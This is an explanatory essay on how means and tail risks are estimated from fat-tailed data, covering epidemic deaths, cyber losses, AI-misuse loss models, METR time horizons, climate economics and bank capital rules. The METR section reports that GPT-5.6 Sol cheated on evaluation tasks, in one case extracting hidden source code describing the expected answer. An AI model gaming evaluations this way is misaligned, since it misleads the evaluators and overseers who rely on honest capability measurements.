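*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the standard method for estimating a tail exponent. The analyst chooses a threshold, keeps only the n observations above it and divides each by the threshold. The estimate is n divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of these ratios.

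Suppose five cyber losses exceed a threshold of $1m, at $1.2m, $1.5m, $2m, $4m and $20m. The natural logarithms of these losses, in millions of dollars, add up to 5.66, so the estimated tail exponent is 5 / 5.66 = 0.88, which implies an infinite mean. But the standard error is 0.88 / √5 = 0.39, so the data are also compatible with an exponent of 1.5, which implies a mean of $3m.

A poor method can give the wrong tail exponent even with plenty of data. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5. The formula above recovered 1.50. An older method, which fits a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic axes, gave 0.39 or 0.19 depending on the widths of the bars. Either estimate would have led an analyst to think the mean was infinite when it was finite.

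The threshold is also difficult to choose, because a high one leaves few observations and a low one includes smaller losses that may not follow a Pareto distribution. Clauset and colleagues recommend checking that the Pareto curve fits acceptably (a p-value above 0.1) and then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal. They accept that an analyst can rarely be certain that real data follow a Pareto tail. On logarithmic axes, the exceedance probability of a Pareto tail is a straight line, while that of a lognormal bends gradually downwards. If the lognormal is wide, the bend may be too slight to detect with a few dozen large observations.

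### Epidemic deaths and a known maximum

An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) use this limit to calculate a finite mean from data that seem to have an infinite one. Their list of 72 epidemics goes back to 429 BC. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb first rescale the death tolls so that the maximum, the entire world population, becomes infinite. A toll y becomes L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L)), where H is the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion and L is the smallest toll under consideration. This hardly changes the tolls of recorded epidemics. For example, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 139 million. But a toll of 90% of the world's population becomes 2.3 times the population. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a separate scale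 parameter, to the rescaled tolls above 200,000, convert the fitted curve back to real deaths, and calculate its mean.

Only 25 epidemics are above the threshold. The estimated tail exponent is 0.62 (1 / 1.62). The standard error on the 1.62 is 0.52, which gives a 95% interval for the exponent of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could point to a finite mean for the stretched tolls, though they doubt it. They estimate that the mean toll above the threshold is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the data. Their estimate of the mean for all epidemics on the list is 7 million.

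The published parameters seem to imply a higher figure. The formula gives 20.1 million if the scale parameter is about 211,000, but that value describes the whole distribution. The curve fitted to epidemics above the threshold has a scale of 1.17 million. With that scale, the formula gives about 57 million above the threshold and about 20 million overall.

Knowing the maximum, H, helps, but the exponent is a much bigger source of uncertainty. Halving H would lower the mean above the threshold only from 57 million to about 43 million. Moving the exponent down or up from 1.62 by one standard error, with the scale fixed, would change that mean to about 14 million or 147 million, respectively.

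Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics. It passed the usual test with a p-value of 0.95, and a Pareto tail above 33,000 deaths passed with a p-value of 0.21. When Corral compared the two directly, the lognormal fitted significantly better, but when he kept only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths, neither curve fitted significantly better than the other. The evidence for the lognormal therefore comes from the smaller epidemics, which contribute little to the mean.

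Corral also found that the estimated exponent kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. His fitted curve implies estimates of about 0.35 above 33,000 deaths, 0.46 above 350,000 and 0.65 above 10 million. Simulated lognormal data also reproduced the plots that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean.

Corral's fitted lognormal has a finite mean of about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist, so even the lognormal has to be capped at the world population.

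| Calculation from the same 72 epidemics | Mean deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Average of the recorded tolls | 4.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's published mean | 7 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's method with the scale fitted above the threshold | about 20 million |
| Corral's lognormal, no cap | about 25 million |
| Corral's lognormal, capped at 7.7 billion | about 14 million |
| Average after rescaling each toll to today's population | about 85 million |

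The median of Corral's curve is about 73,000, close to the 76,000 in the data. The median changes more in the last row, which uses tolls that Cirillo and Taleb rescaled to today's population by keeping each toll's share of the population at the time. This rescaling raises the median almost tenfold, to about 740,000, and the average by a factor of 17. The Black Death and the Plague of Justinian together then account for about four-fifths of all deaths on the list.

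The data are poor, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge. Their estimate of the exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every toll by up to 20% and dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. But the tolls in their sources differ by far more than 20%. For the Spanish flu, their table gives a range of 17 million to 100 million deaths. Covid-19, which has since killed millions, appears with 133,500 deaths because they were writing in April 2020. It therefore fell below the threshold and had no effect on the fitted tail.

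### Cyber losses

Cyber losses have no maximum as clear as the world's population, and researchers disagree about the exponent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites two studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines losses from 2008 to 2020 and also finds exponents below 1 across business sectors, which it describes as a threat to the insurability of cyber risk. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimates about 1.24 from cybercrime complaints, which would make the mean finite. The data may explain part of the difference, because fraud makes up 87% of those complaints and few frauds can cost as much as the shutdown of a multinational company.

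The table shows what the disagreement means for a loss that exceeds $1m, if the tail above that point is exactly Pareto.

| Tail exponent | Median ($m) | Mean with a cap at $100bn ($m) | Mean with a cap at $1,000bn ($m) | Mean with no cap ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 159 | 358 | infinite |
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 14.8 | infinite |
| 1.24 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

With an exponent of 1.24, the cap hardly affects the mean. With an exponent of 0.65, raising the cap tenfold more than doubles the mean, to about 70 times the mean at 1.24. The median varies by less than a factor of two across the table.

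More data could settle some of this. If the estimated tail exponent is 0.7, about 21 tail observations are enough for a 95% interval that excludes 1, but an estimate of 0.9 requires about 310. These calculations assume independent losses and a Pareto tail. The review also cites a study of bank losses in which six of eight business lines had exponents below 1, though only two were significantly below. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives several examples in which infinite-mean models fit better than finite-mean ones, but cautions that nobody can be sure that a real data set came from such a model. Practitioners can avoid infinite means by cutting the distribution off or attaching a thinner tail far out, but they have to choose where to do so.

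### Models of losses from AI misuse

The nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues estimate expected annual losses in dollars. Their main results are ratios of the mean loss when attackers use AI to the mean loss when they don't, so each ratio depends on the tails of both loss distributions. The error bars show only the middle half of the results and leave out the top quarter, which may contribute much of the mean.

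Two of the nine models, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, give a lower expected loss with the best AI of 2025 than with no AI. The tail explains part of this difference. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one of the nine models, and a language model prompted to act as five experts supplied the other estimates. Its estimates implied that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers slightly. Its intervals were also narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI baseline, and Murray and colleagues say that this lowered the expected loss further.

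In the earlier lognormal example, narrowing the 90% interval from between $1bn and $1,000bn to between $5bn and $200bn leaves the median at $32bn but cuts the mean from $287bn to $59bn. A forecaster who only sounded more confident would therefore appear to have found that risk was about 80% lower.

Only one model had both human and simulated experts. Its human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The human experts' distribution also had a heavier tail.

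Murray and colleagues limit the damage per attack with the bounded PERT curve described earlier. In their uncertainty analysis, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contribute to the spread of the results to a similar degree. But the analysis keeps the type of curve and the fitting method fixed, so it doesn't test how much the mean depends on the bound.

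*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses one bounded family of distributions throughout for simplicity, and mentions the lognormal as an alternative for costs. It also warns that the experts' ranges express uncertainty about an average, not the spread of individual losses, so the method probably underestimates total risk if losses have a fat tail. If the exponent for cyber losses is about 0.65, the average damage per attack is finite only because of a cap. Experts who give a plausible range for that average are then implicitly choosing a cap.

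The same paper proposes checking the models against future losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses don't change, that is strong evidence against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because even if the risk stays constant, the chance that one year's largest loss is more than ten times the previous year's is 1 / (1 + 10^α), where α is the tail exponent. This chance is 18% for an exponent of 0.65 and 5% for 1.24. The number of attacks and their success rate are easier to check, and the paper suggests that security firms might see changes in both. Checking them would improve the estimate of how often losses occur but add little information about the largest losses.

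### METR's time horizons

Measurements of AI capabilities also have a tail problem when the tests are too easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task it can complete half the time. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR measures the model's success rate on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate it, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. If a model completed every task, the results would give a lower limit on its horizon but no upper limit.

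In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, the larger set was no longer enough, because only five of its tasks took 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the high upper end to the model's success on some of METR's hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that METR has often had to guess, rather than measure, how long the longest tasks take people. If those guesses were all double the true times, the estimated horizons in that range would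 be about double too.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating affected the estimate more than sampling error did. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave the 71 hours mentioned earlier, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

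METR did not consider the other two figures robust either. But it concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In effect, it used outside evidence to rule out the upper part of an interval that its own tasks could not narrow.

A modeller who used the interval without that evidence would get a mean that depends heavily on where she caps the horizon. Suppose she treats the interval as a probability distribution with a median of 71 hours and fits a separate lognormal curve on each side to match the two ends. The mean horizon is about 830 hours with a cap of 11,400 hours, 1,450 with a cap of 100,000 and 2,050 with no cap, while the median stays at 71. This would matter if, for example, she assumed that an AI model's economic value was proportional to its horizon.

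Forecast dates are much less sensitive to this very wide interval, because timeline models that extrapolate METR's trend count doublings. If horizons double every four months, a model with a horizon of 71 hours is about 19 months away from 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A model at 13 hours is 29 months away, and one at 11,400 hours passed that point about ten months ago. The interval therefore becomes a range of just over three years. The very late dates that dominate a mean arrival date depend on whether the doubling stops, which no measurement of a current model can determine.

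METR has since added harder tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

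If that second-hand figure is right, Astra's horizon is around 40 hours, less than the 71 and 270 hours estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that cheating and the shortage of long tasks considerably inflated Sol's estimates. In January, Cotra had forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, so Astra's horizon would be close to the top of her range.

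METR can write longer tasks when models get too good for the old ones, but nobody can produce new observations of pandemics or record cyber losses in this way. But longer tasks help a forecaster only if they measure the ability she cares about. Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because they could be scored automatically, they involved no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely had consequences. The November update includes some tasks that require more judgement, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon to predict the automation of AI research therefore has to assume how far success on automatically scored tasks carries over to work that requires more judgement.

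## How climate economics and bank regulation handled the same problem

Climate economists compare the cost of cutting emissions with the expected benefit, much of which may come from avoiding a small chance of extreme warming. Bank regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, which are usually small but occasionally ruinous. Both fields have argued at length about means that depend on rarely observed tails, with economists focusing mainly on where to put a bound and regulators on whether to use a mean at all.

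### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns consumption about two centuries from now, net of climate damage. In his main example, the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation, which represents scientists' uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. An economist has to estimate the standard deviation from n observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n studies.

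Because the standard deviation is uncertain, the forecast is an average of many normal curves, and the widest ones supply most of the probability far from the centre. Extreme outcomes are therefore much more likely than they would be if the standard deviation were known to be small. Weitzman starts from a prior in which the density of a standard deviation s is proportional to s^(−k), where a higher k means more prior knowledge. With n observations, the average is a Student's t distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only as the distance to the power n + k. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it normal.

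The theorem also depends on how people value consumption when they have very little. Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion, which makes marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, equal to C^(−η) when consumption is C. With η = 2, a common choice, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If the logarithm of consumption falls by y, marginal utility grows by a factor of e^(ηy). Expected marginal utility therefore involves the integral of e^(ηy) times a density that shrinks like y^(−(n+k)). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite however large n is. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

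John Geweke had found the same problem in 2001, without reference to climate. Nordhaus (2010) explains in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Geweke showed expected utility is finite if consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance, but can be minus infinity if the mean and variance have to be learned from data. Geweke therefore called the existence of expected utility "fragile".

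The infinity comes from extremely low consumption. For a pure power-law tail, the product of e^(ηy) and y^(−(n+k)) falls until y reaches (n + k) / η, then rises. If n + k is 30 and η is 2, the turning point is at y = 15, where consumption is about one three-millionth of its central value. Almost any sensible floor on consumption would exclude values that low. If n + k is 6, the turning point is at y = 3, where consumption is 5% of its central value, and a floor would have to be much higher to exclude the rise. Weitzman thinks climate change is like the second case because people have so little experience of extreme warming.

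### Weitzman's own bound

Weitzman makes the mean finite by setting a floor on consumption. He derives the floor from λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to lower the probability of its destruction. When η is 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + λ) of today's consumption. Estimates of what people pay to reduce their risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which gives a floor of about 1%. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for a whole civilisation. A λ of 1,000 would give a floor of about 0.1%.

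Weitzman gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 0.5% chance of ending all life. If λ is 1,000, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. In this example, that share is qλ / (1 + qλ), where q is the probability of the catastrophe, so it would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. Weitzman hopes to estimate λ to within a factor of ten at best, so the share could be anywhere from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

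The probability in this example is fixed, so the answer varies only because the value of avoiding the catastrophe is uncertain. Learning more about the shape of the tail would not help.

### Nordhaus on the special conditions

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but thought the theorem's conditions were too restrictive for it to apply to most uncertain situations. His 2010 draft identifies two conditions: marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must fall slowly enough that the rise in marginal utility outweighs the fall in probability.

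He finds the first condition unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Under Weitzman's utility function, however, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a fatal impact were 10^(−1,000,000).

Nordhaus tested the second condition using declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst declines. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 (standard error 0.16) for all large declines and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, because expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion η exceeded the exponent by at least one.

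That condition appears to be off by one. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^k, expected marginal utility, the average of c^(−η), is finite only when η is below k. Nordhaus's condition, η below k + 1, is the one for finite expected utility. If k is 2.4, a risk aversion (η) of 2.4 is enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. Estimates of risk aversion commonly run from 1.5 to 4, so even Nordhaus's threshold of 3.4 falls within the range.

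The data also contain no collapse of the whole world economy. The most extreme declines in the sample all come from Liberia, and a country in crisis can often trade with richer ones or receive aid from them. These records are useful evidence about national disasters, but we can learn little from them about how the world would cope with 15°C of warming.

Another objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. A choice between two policies depends on the difference they make, which can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite. For example, if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they might do would not affect the choice between asteroid defences. This argument is weaker for emissions, since cutting them should reduce the chance of extreme warming.

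### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that marginal utility should be very large when consumption is close to zero, but sees no reason for it to be infinite. He caps it and compares two distributions of warming, one with a Pareto tail with an exponent of 4/3 and the other a thin-tailed exponential. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1% with the Pareto tail and 0.7% with the exponential. For more than 20°C, the chances are 1.7% and 0.0045%, respectively.

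In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C reduces it by 91%. Marginal utility is then (1 + T)^η, which equals 1 without warming. Above the temperature at which the cap applies, marginal utility stays constant, either at the value it has reached or at a multiple of that value that allows for deaths or the loss of future generations. The table applies his formulas with η = 2.

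| Temperature at which the cap applies | Pareto | Exponential | Pareto, cap tripled | Exponential, cap tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7.9 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| 10°C | 12.8 | 12.6 | 22.7 | 14.3 |
| 15°C | 17.0 | 13.0 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 20°C | 20.8 | 13.0 | 36.1 | 13.0 |
| 50°C | 39.3 | 13.0 | 66.8 | 13.0 |
| No cap | infinite | 13.0 | infinite | 13.0 |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on emission cuts than the fat-tailed one. This is because the thin-tailed distribution gives a higher probability to warming of 2 or 3 degrees, and the low cap removes most of the extra weight in the fat Pareto tail. Pindyck concludes that the debate has focused too much on whether the tail is fat, since a thin tail can also justify strong action if a catastrophe is likely and costly enough.

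But the table also supports Weitzman. Raising the cap from 10°C to 50°C triples the expected value under the Pareto distribution and hardly changes it under the exponential. With η = 3, the same increase multiplies the Pareto result by 13, from 97 to about 1,260.

Pindyck also tries an exponential distribution with the same mean as the Pareto, 3°C. The expected value without a cap rises from 13 to 25, and the Pareto result exceeds it only if the cap is above about 26°C. This comparison is less even, because the new exponential gives a 22% chance of warming above 4.5°C, about twice the Pareto figure, but it shows that changing the body of a distribution can matter as much as changing its tail. Pindyck knows of no data that could settle which distribution is right.

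He also points out that an analyst can't work out how much to spend on each catastrophe separately, even when every expected loss is finite. Suppose society would pay 10% of its income to avoid a climate catastrophe if that were the only threat. With twelve equally serious threats, the same reasoning would require 120% of income.

### A bound on the temperature

*Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow, 2010) puts the bound on warming instead. Nordhaus notes that the paper proved a finite upper limit on the uncertain climate parameter is enough to prevent the theorem's infinite result.

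Nordhaus proposes estimating such a limit from Antarctic ice, which records about 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases more carbon dioxide. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide attributes both effects to carbon dioxide, so it overestimates carbon dioxide's influence and its result can serve as an upper limit. The regression gives 10.8°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus suggests truncating the distribution at about 12°C.

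How much this helps depends on the damage warming does. The next table uses Pindyck's Pareto distribution and η = 2, but truncates warming instead of capping marginal utility. The middle column keeps his damage function. The last column uses one of Weitzman's damage functions, in which each degree of warming destroys the same percentage of remaining consumption. Both assume a 91% loss at 10°C.

| Maximum warming | Expected marginal utility, Pindyck's damages | Expected marginal utility, constant percentage per degree |
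|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 20°C | 13.5 | 48 |
| 30°C | 17.9 | about 2,000 |
| No maximum | infinite | infinite |

Raising the maximum from 12°C to 20°C increases the result by less than half in the middle column and by a factor of nine in the last. The ice-core limit applies to one doubling of carbon dioxide, and a tripling would allow up to 19°C, so the limit does not rule out the higher figure. Nobody has observed an economy at either temperature, so no data can show which column is closer to the truth.

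Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He granted that physics might limit the temperature, but thought economists knew so little about damage at high temperatures that the welfare loss would still be unbounded for practical purposes. Economists could easily replace infinity with a finite number, he argued, but that number would depend on a bound that nobody understands well.

His own probabilities of extreme warming were also open to challenge. He took 22 studies of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Each gave a level of warming that had a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these levels averaged 7°C. After roughly allowing for carbon released by thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper percentiles gives too much weight to uninformative studies. Suppose one study estimates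 a mean from 10 observations and another from 10,000, with upper limits 0.52 and 0.016 above the true mean. The two limits average 0.27, but pooling all the data gives a limit of 0.016. But the climate studies were not fully independent, so pooling them as if they were would make the tail too thin.

### Millner and later work

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner found that the objections about policy and fat tails were valid against Weitzman's original model, but that a modest extension could meet them. He thought the objection to the utility function was stronger. Accepting it means that economists have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be for society. Millner showed that bounding each person's utility does not settle this, because some reasonable-looking rules for combining individual preferences still treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad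 for society. The usual welfare functions also handle changes in population poorly, which matters because a catastrophe could kill billions of people. Millner proposed an alternative that gives catastrophes less weight.

In a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. Those ideas depend on whether damage grows faster than its probability shrinks over the range that people care about, and they don't require an infinite mean.

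Two later studies support this weaker claim. *High impact, low probability?* put fat-tailed distributions into a full climate-economy model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail. The rate at which people discount the future could still matter, though Weitzman had suggested that it might be secondary. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. In the lognormal loss forecast at the start, which also has a finite mean, the top 5% contributed a similar share, two-thirds of the mean.

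Weitzman had used an upper percentile of 7°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Better evidence has since lowered that figure considerably, but has not provided an upper bound. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and the distant past, and put the 95th percentile at 4.7°C. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, but said that it could not rule out values above 5°C.

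### Two ways to measure a bank's risk

Value at risk is a quantile of losses. If a bank's 99% value at risk over ten days is $100m, it has a 1% chance of losing more than $100m in ten days. Expected shortfall is the mean loss beyond a quantile, so the 97.5% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. From 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allowed them to use 99% value at risk to calculate the capital they needed for trading.

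Value at risk has the same flaw as the median, in that the figures for separate risks can add up to less than the figure for the total. If two independent loans each have a 0.8% chance of losing $100m and otherwise lose nothing, the 99% value at risk is zero for each loan but $100m for both together, since the chance that at least one fails is 1.6%. Most regulators would want a measure to be subadditive, meaning that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. Expected shortfall has this property. At the 97.5% level, it is 0.8% × $100m / 2.5% = $32m for each loan and $64m for the two together.

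Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) showed in *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures* that subadditivity conflicts with robustness. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of the data changes it only slightly. For measures that are weighted averages of quantiles, subadditivity requires giving worse losses at least as much weight as milder ones, so the very worst losses must count, but robustness requires giving the most extreme quantiles no weight.

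Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 trading days and its worst loss is $1,050m instead of $50m. The 97.5% expected shortfall, the average of the worst 25 losses, rises by $40m. The 99% value at risk doesn't change because it depends on roughly the tenth-worst loss. Cont and his colleagues suggested a compromise, averaging quantiles but leaving out the most extreme ones. This measure is robust but, unlike expected shortfall, not subadditive.

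Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, argued that robustness matters more in a rule regulators have to enforce. Two banks with the same portfolio might choose different tail families that fit their data about equally well, and that choice should not make their capital requirements very different. They proposed replacing the mean of the losses beyond a quantile with their median, which is now usually called median shortfall.

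Median shortfall has the same flaw as value at risk because it is also a quantile. Half of the worst 2.5% of losses lie above the 98.75th percentile, so the 97.5% median shortfall equals the 98.75% value at risk. Likewise, the 98% median shortfall equals the old 99% value at risk. For the two loans above, the 97.5% median shortfall is zero for each loan alone and $100m for both together.

The table compares the two alternatives with 99% value at risk for normal losses with a mean of zero and for losses with a Pareto tail.

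| Distribution of losses | 97.5% expected shortfall / 99% value at risk | 97.5% median shortfall / 99% value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.82 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | infinite | 0.80 |

### Why Basel chose the mean of the tail

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee worried more about what value at risk ignored than about how stable it was. A bank judged by a quantile such as value at risk can look safer by moving its losses further into the tail. Suppose a bank sells insurance that has a 0.5% chance of costing it $1bn. Its 99% value at risk is zero, and remains zero if the possible loss grows to $10bn. The 97.5% median shortfall is also zero in both cases, but the 97.5% expected shortfall rises from $200m to $2bn.

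The Committee proposed expected shortfall in 2012 and adopted it in its 2016 standard for market risk, which it revised in 2019. It chose the 97.5% level because it would capture about as much risk as 99% value at risk, as the first row of the table shows for normally distributed losses. It also expected expected shortfall to be generally more stable. Averaging the worst 2.5% of losses uses more observations than estimating the 99th percentile. If the tail isn't too heavy, the extra observations can outweigh the effect of an occasional outlier. Stock returns typically have tail exponents of around 3, so their expected shortfall is finite and not much above the value at risk.

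Regulators require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a year of severe market stress, which has only about six days in its worst 2.5%. Banks also still use value at risk to check their models, because it is easy to count the days when losses exceed a quantile. On average, losses exceed a correct 99% daily value at risk on two or three of 250 trading days, and the capital requirement rises if they exceed it on five or more.

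Some risks have too few observed prices for the expected shortfall model. Banks must cover these with a stress scenario at least as severe as the model's standard. If supervisors reject the scenario, the bank has to assume the maximum possible loss.

The Committee went further with operational risk, which includes fraud, system failures and cyberattacks. It had let banks use their own models to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses, a level that a bank should exceed once in a thousand years. The study of bank business lines mentioned earlier found that exponents below 1 were common in data on such losses. In 2017 the Committee dropped these models because they were too complex and their results were too hard to compare. It replaced them with a formula based mainly on a bank's income and its average losses over the previous ten years.

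### When there are no past losses

Climate economists kept the mean and added information about the tail. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there was no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis. In 2010, the US government published four estimates of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Three were means at different discount rates, of $5, $21 and $35. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at the middle discount rate, included to represent unusually severe outcomes. Rennert and colleagues (2022) likewise reported a mean of $185 with a 90% interval of $44 to $413.

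Forecasters of AI catastrophes can present their results this way too, but comparable evidence is harder to get. Climate scientists can use physics and ice cores to narrow the range of possible warming, even though the damage from it remains uncertain. Banks have daily data on losses from ordinary trading, so they find out within a year or so if their estimate of a daily quantile is badly wrong. A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance per year might wait a century for a single test, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

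Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his list of perhaps half a dozen disasters that might compare with climate change. He considered climate change more worrying, partly because published studies implied a specific and alarming probability of extreme warming. He thought the probability of a large asteroid impact was very small and well known from records of orbits and past collisions. Someone forecasting AI has no such record, so she cannot use past frequencies to dismiss the tail. She also has no equivalent of the bank's stress year, so she would have to assume a tail to calculate an expected shortfall. Basel's fallback for risks with too little data is the maximum possible loss, which she could use only by choosing a bound.

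## Which number a decision needs

Most forecasters report the median as their headline figure, for good reasons. In the loss example, analysts who accept the same 90% interval but choose different tails get medians between $28bn and $32bn, but means from $98bn upward, with no limit. Readers can therefore compare medians from different modellers without first comparing their tails. The median is also harder to manipulate. A modeller can make the mean alarming or reassuring by moving a bound that nobody can check. Moving the median much would usually require changing the middle of the distribution, where readers have more evidence. Kou, Peng and Heyde made much the same argument to bank regulators when they proposed median shortfall.

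But the median doesn't depend on how large the outcomes above it are, and in the lognormal version of the forecast, losses above the median account for 98% of the mean. The Basel Committee replaced a quantile with expected shortfall because the quantile had the same limitation, and Weitzman objected to climate analyses that left out the extremes. Taleb and colleagues reject both the median and the mean as headline figures, since they think no single number can describe a fat-tailed risk. Froolow used an average as the headline figure but still considered the whole distribution more informative.

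### The best forecast under a scoring rule

The best single-number forecast depends on the penalty for errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean is best under squared error and the median is best under absolute error. Raising a forecast by $1 adds $1 to the absolute error if the outcome is lower and removes $1 if it is higher, so raising it reduces the expected error until the two are equally likely, which happens at the median. Under squared error, a miss of $10bn is a hundred times as bad as a miss of $1bn, so distant outcomes have more influence on the best forecast, which is the mean.

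A mismatch between the forecast and the scoring rule can make an ignorant forecaster look skilled. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" who knew how the values arose forecast the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The median was less than half the mean every day, so the statistician's forecasts were too high to minimize absolute error. A forecaster who used the same knowledge to report the median had an average absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should name either the target or the scoring rule in advance.

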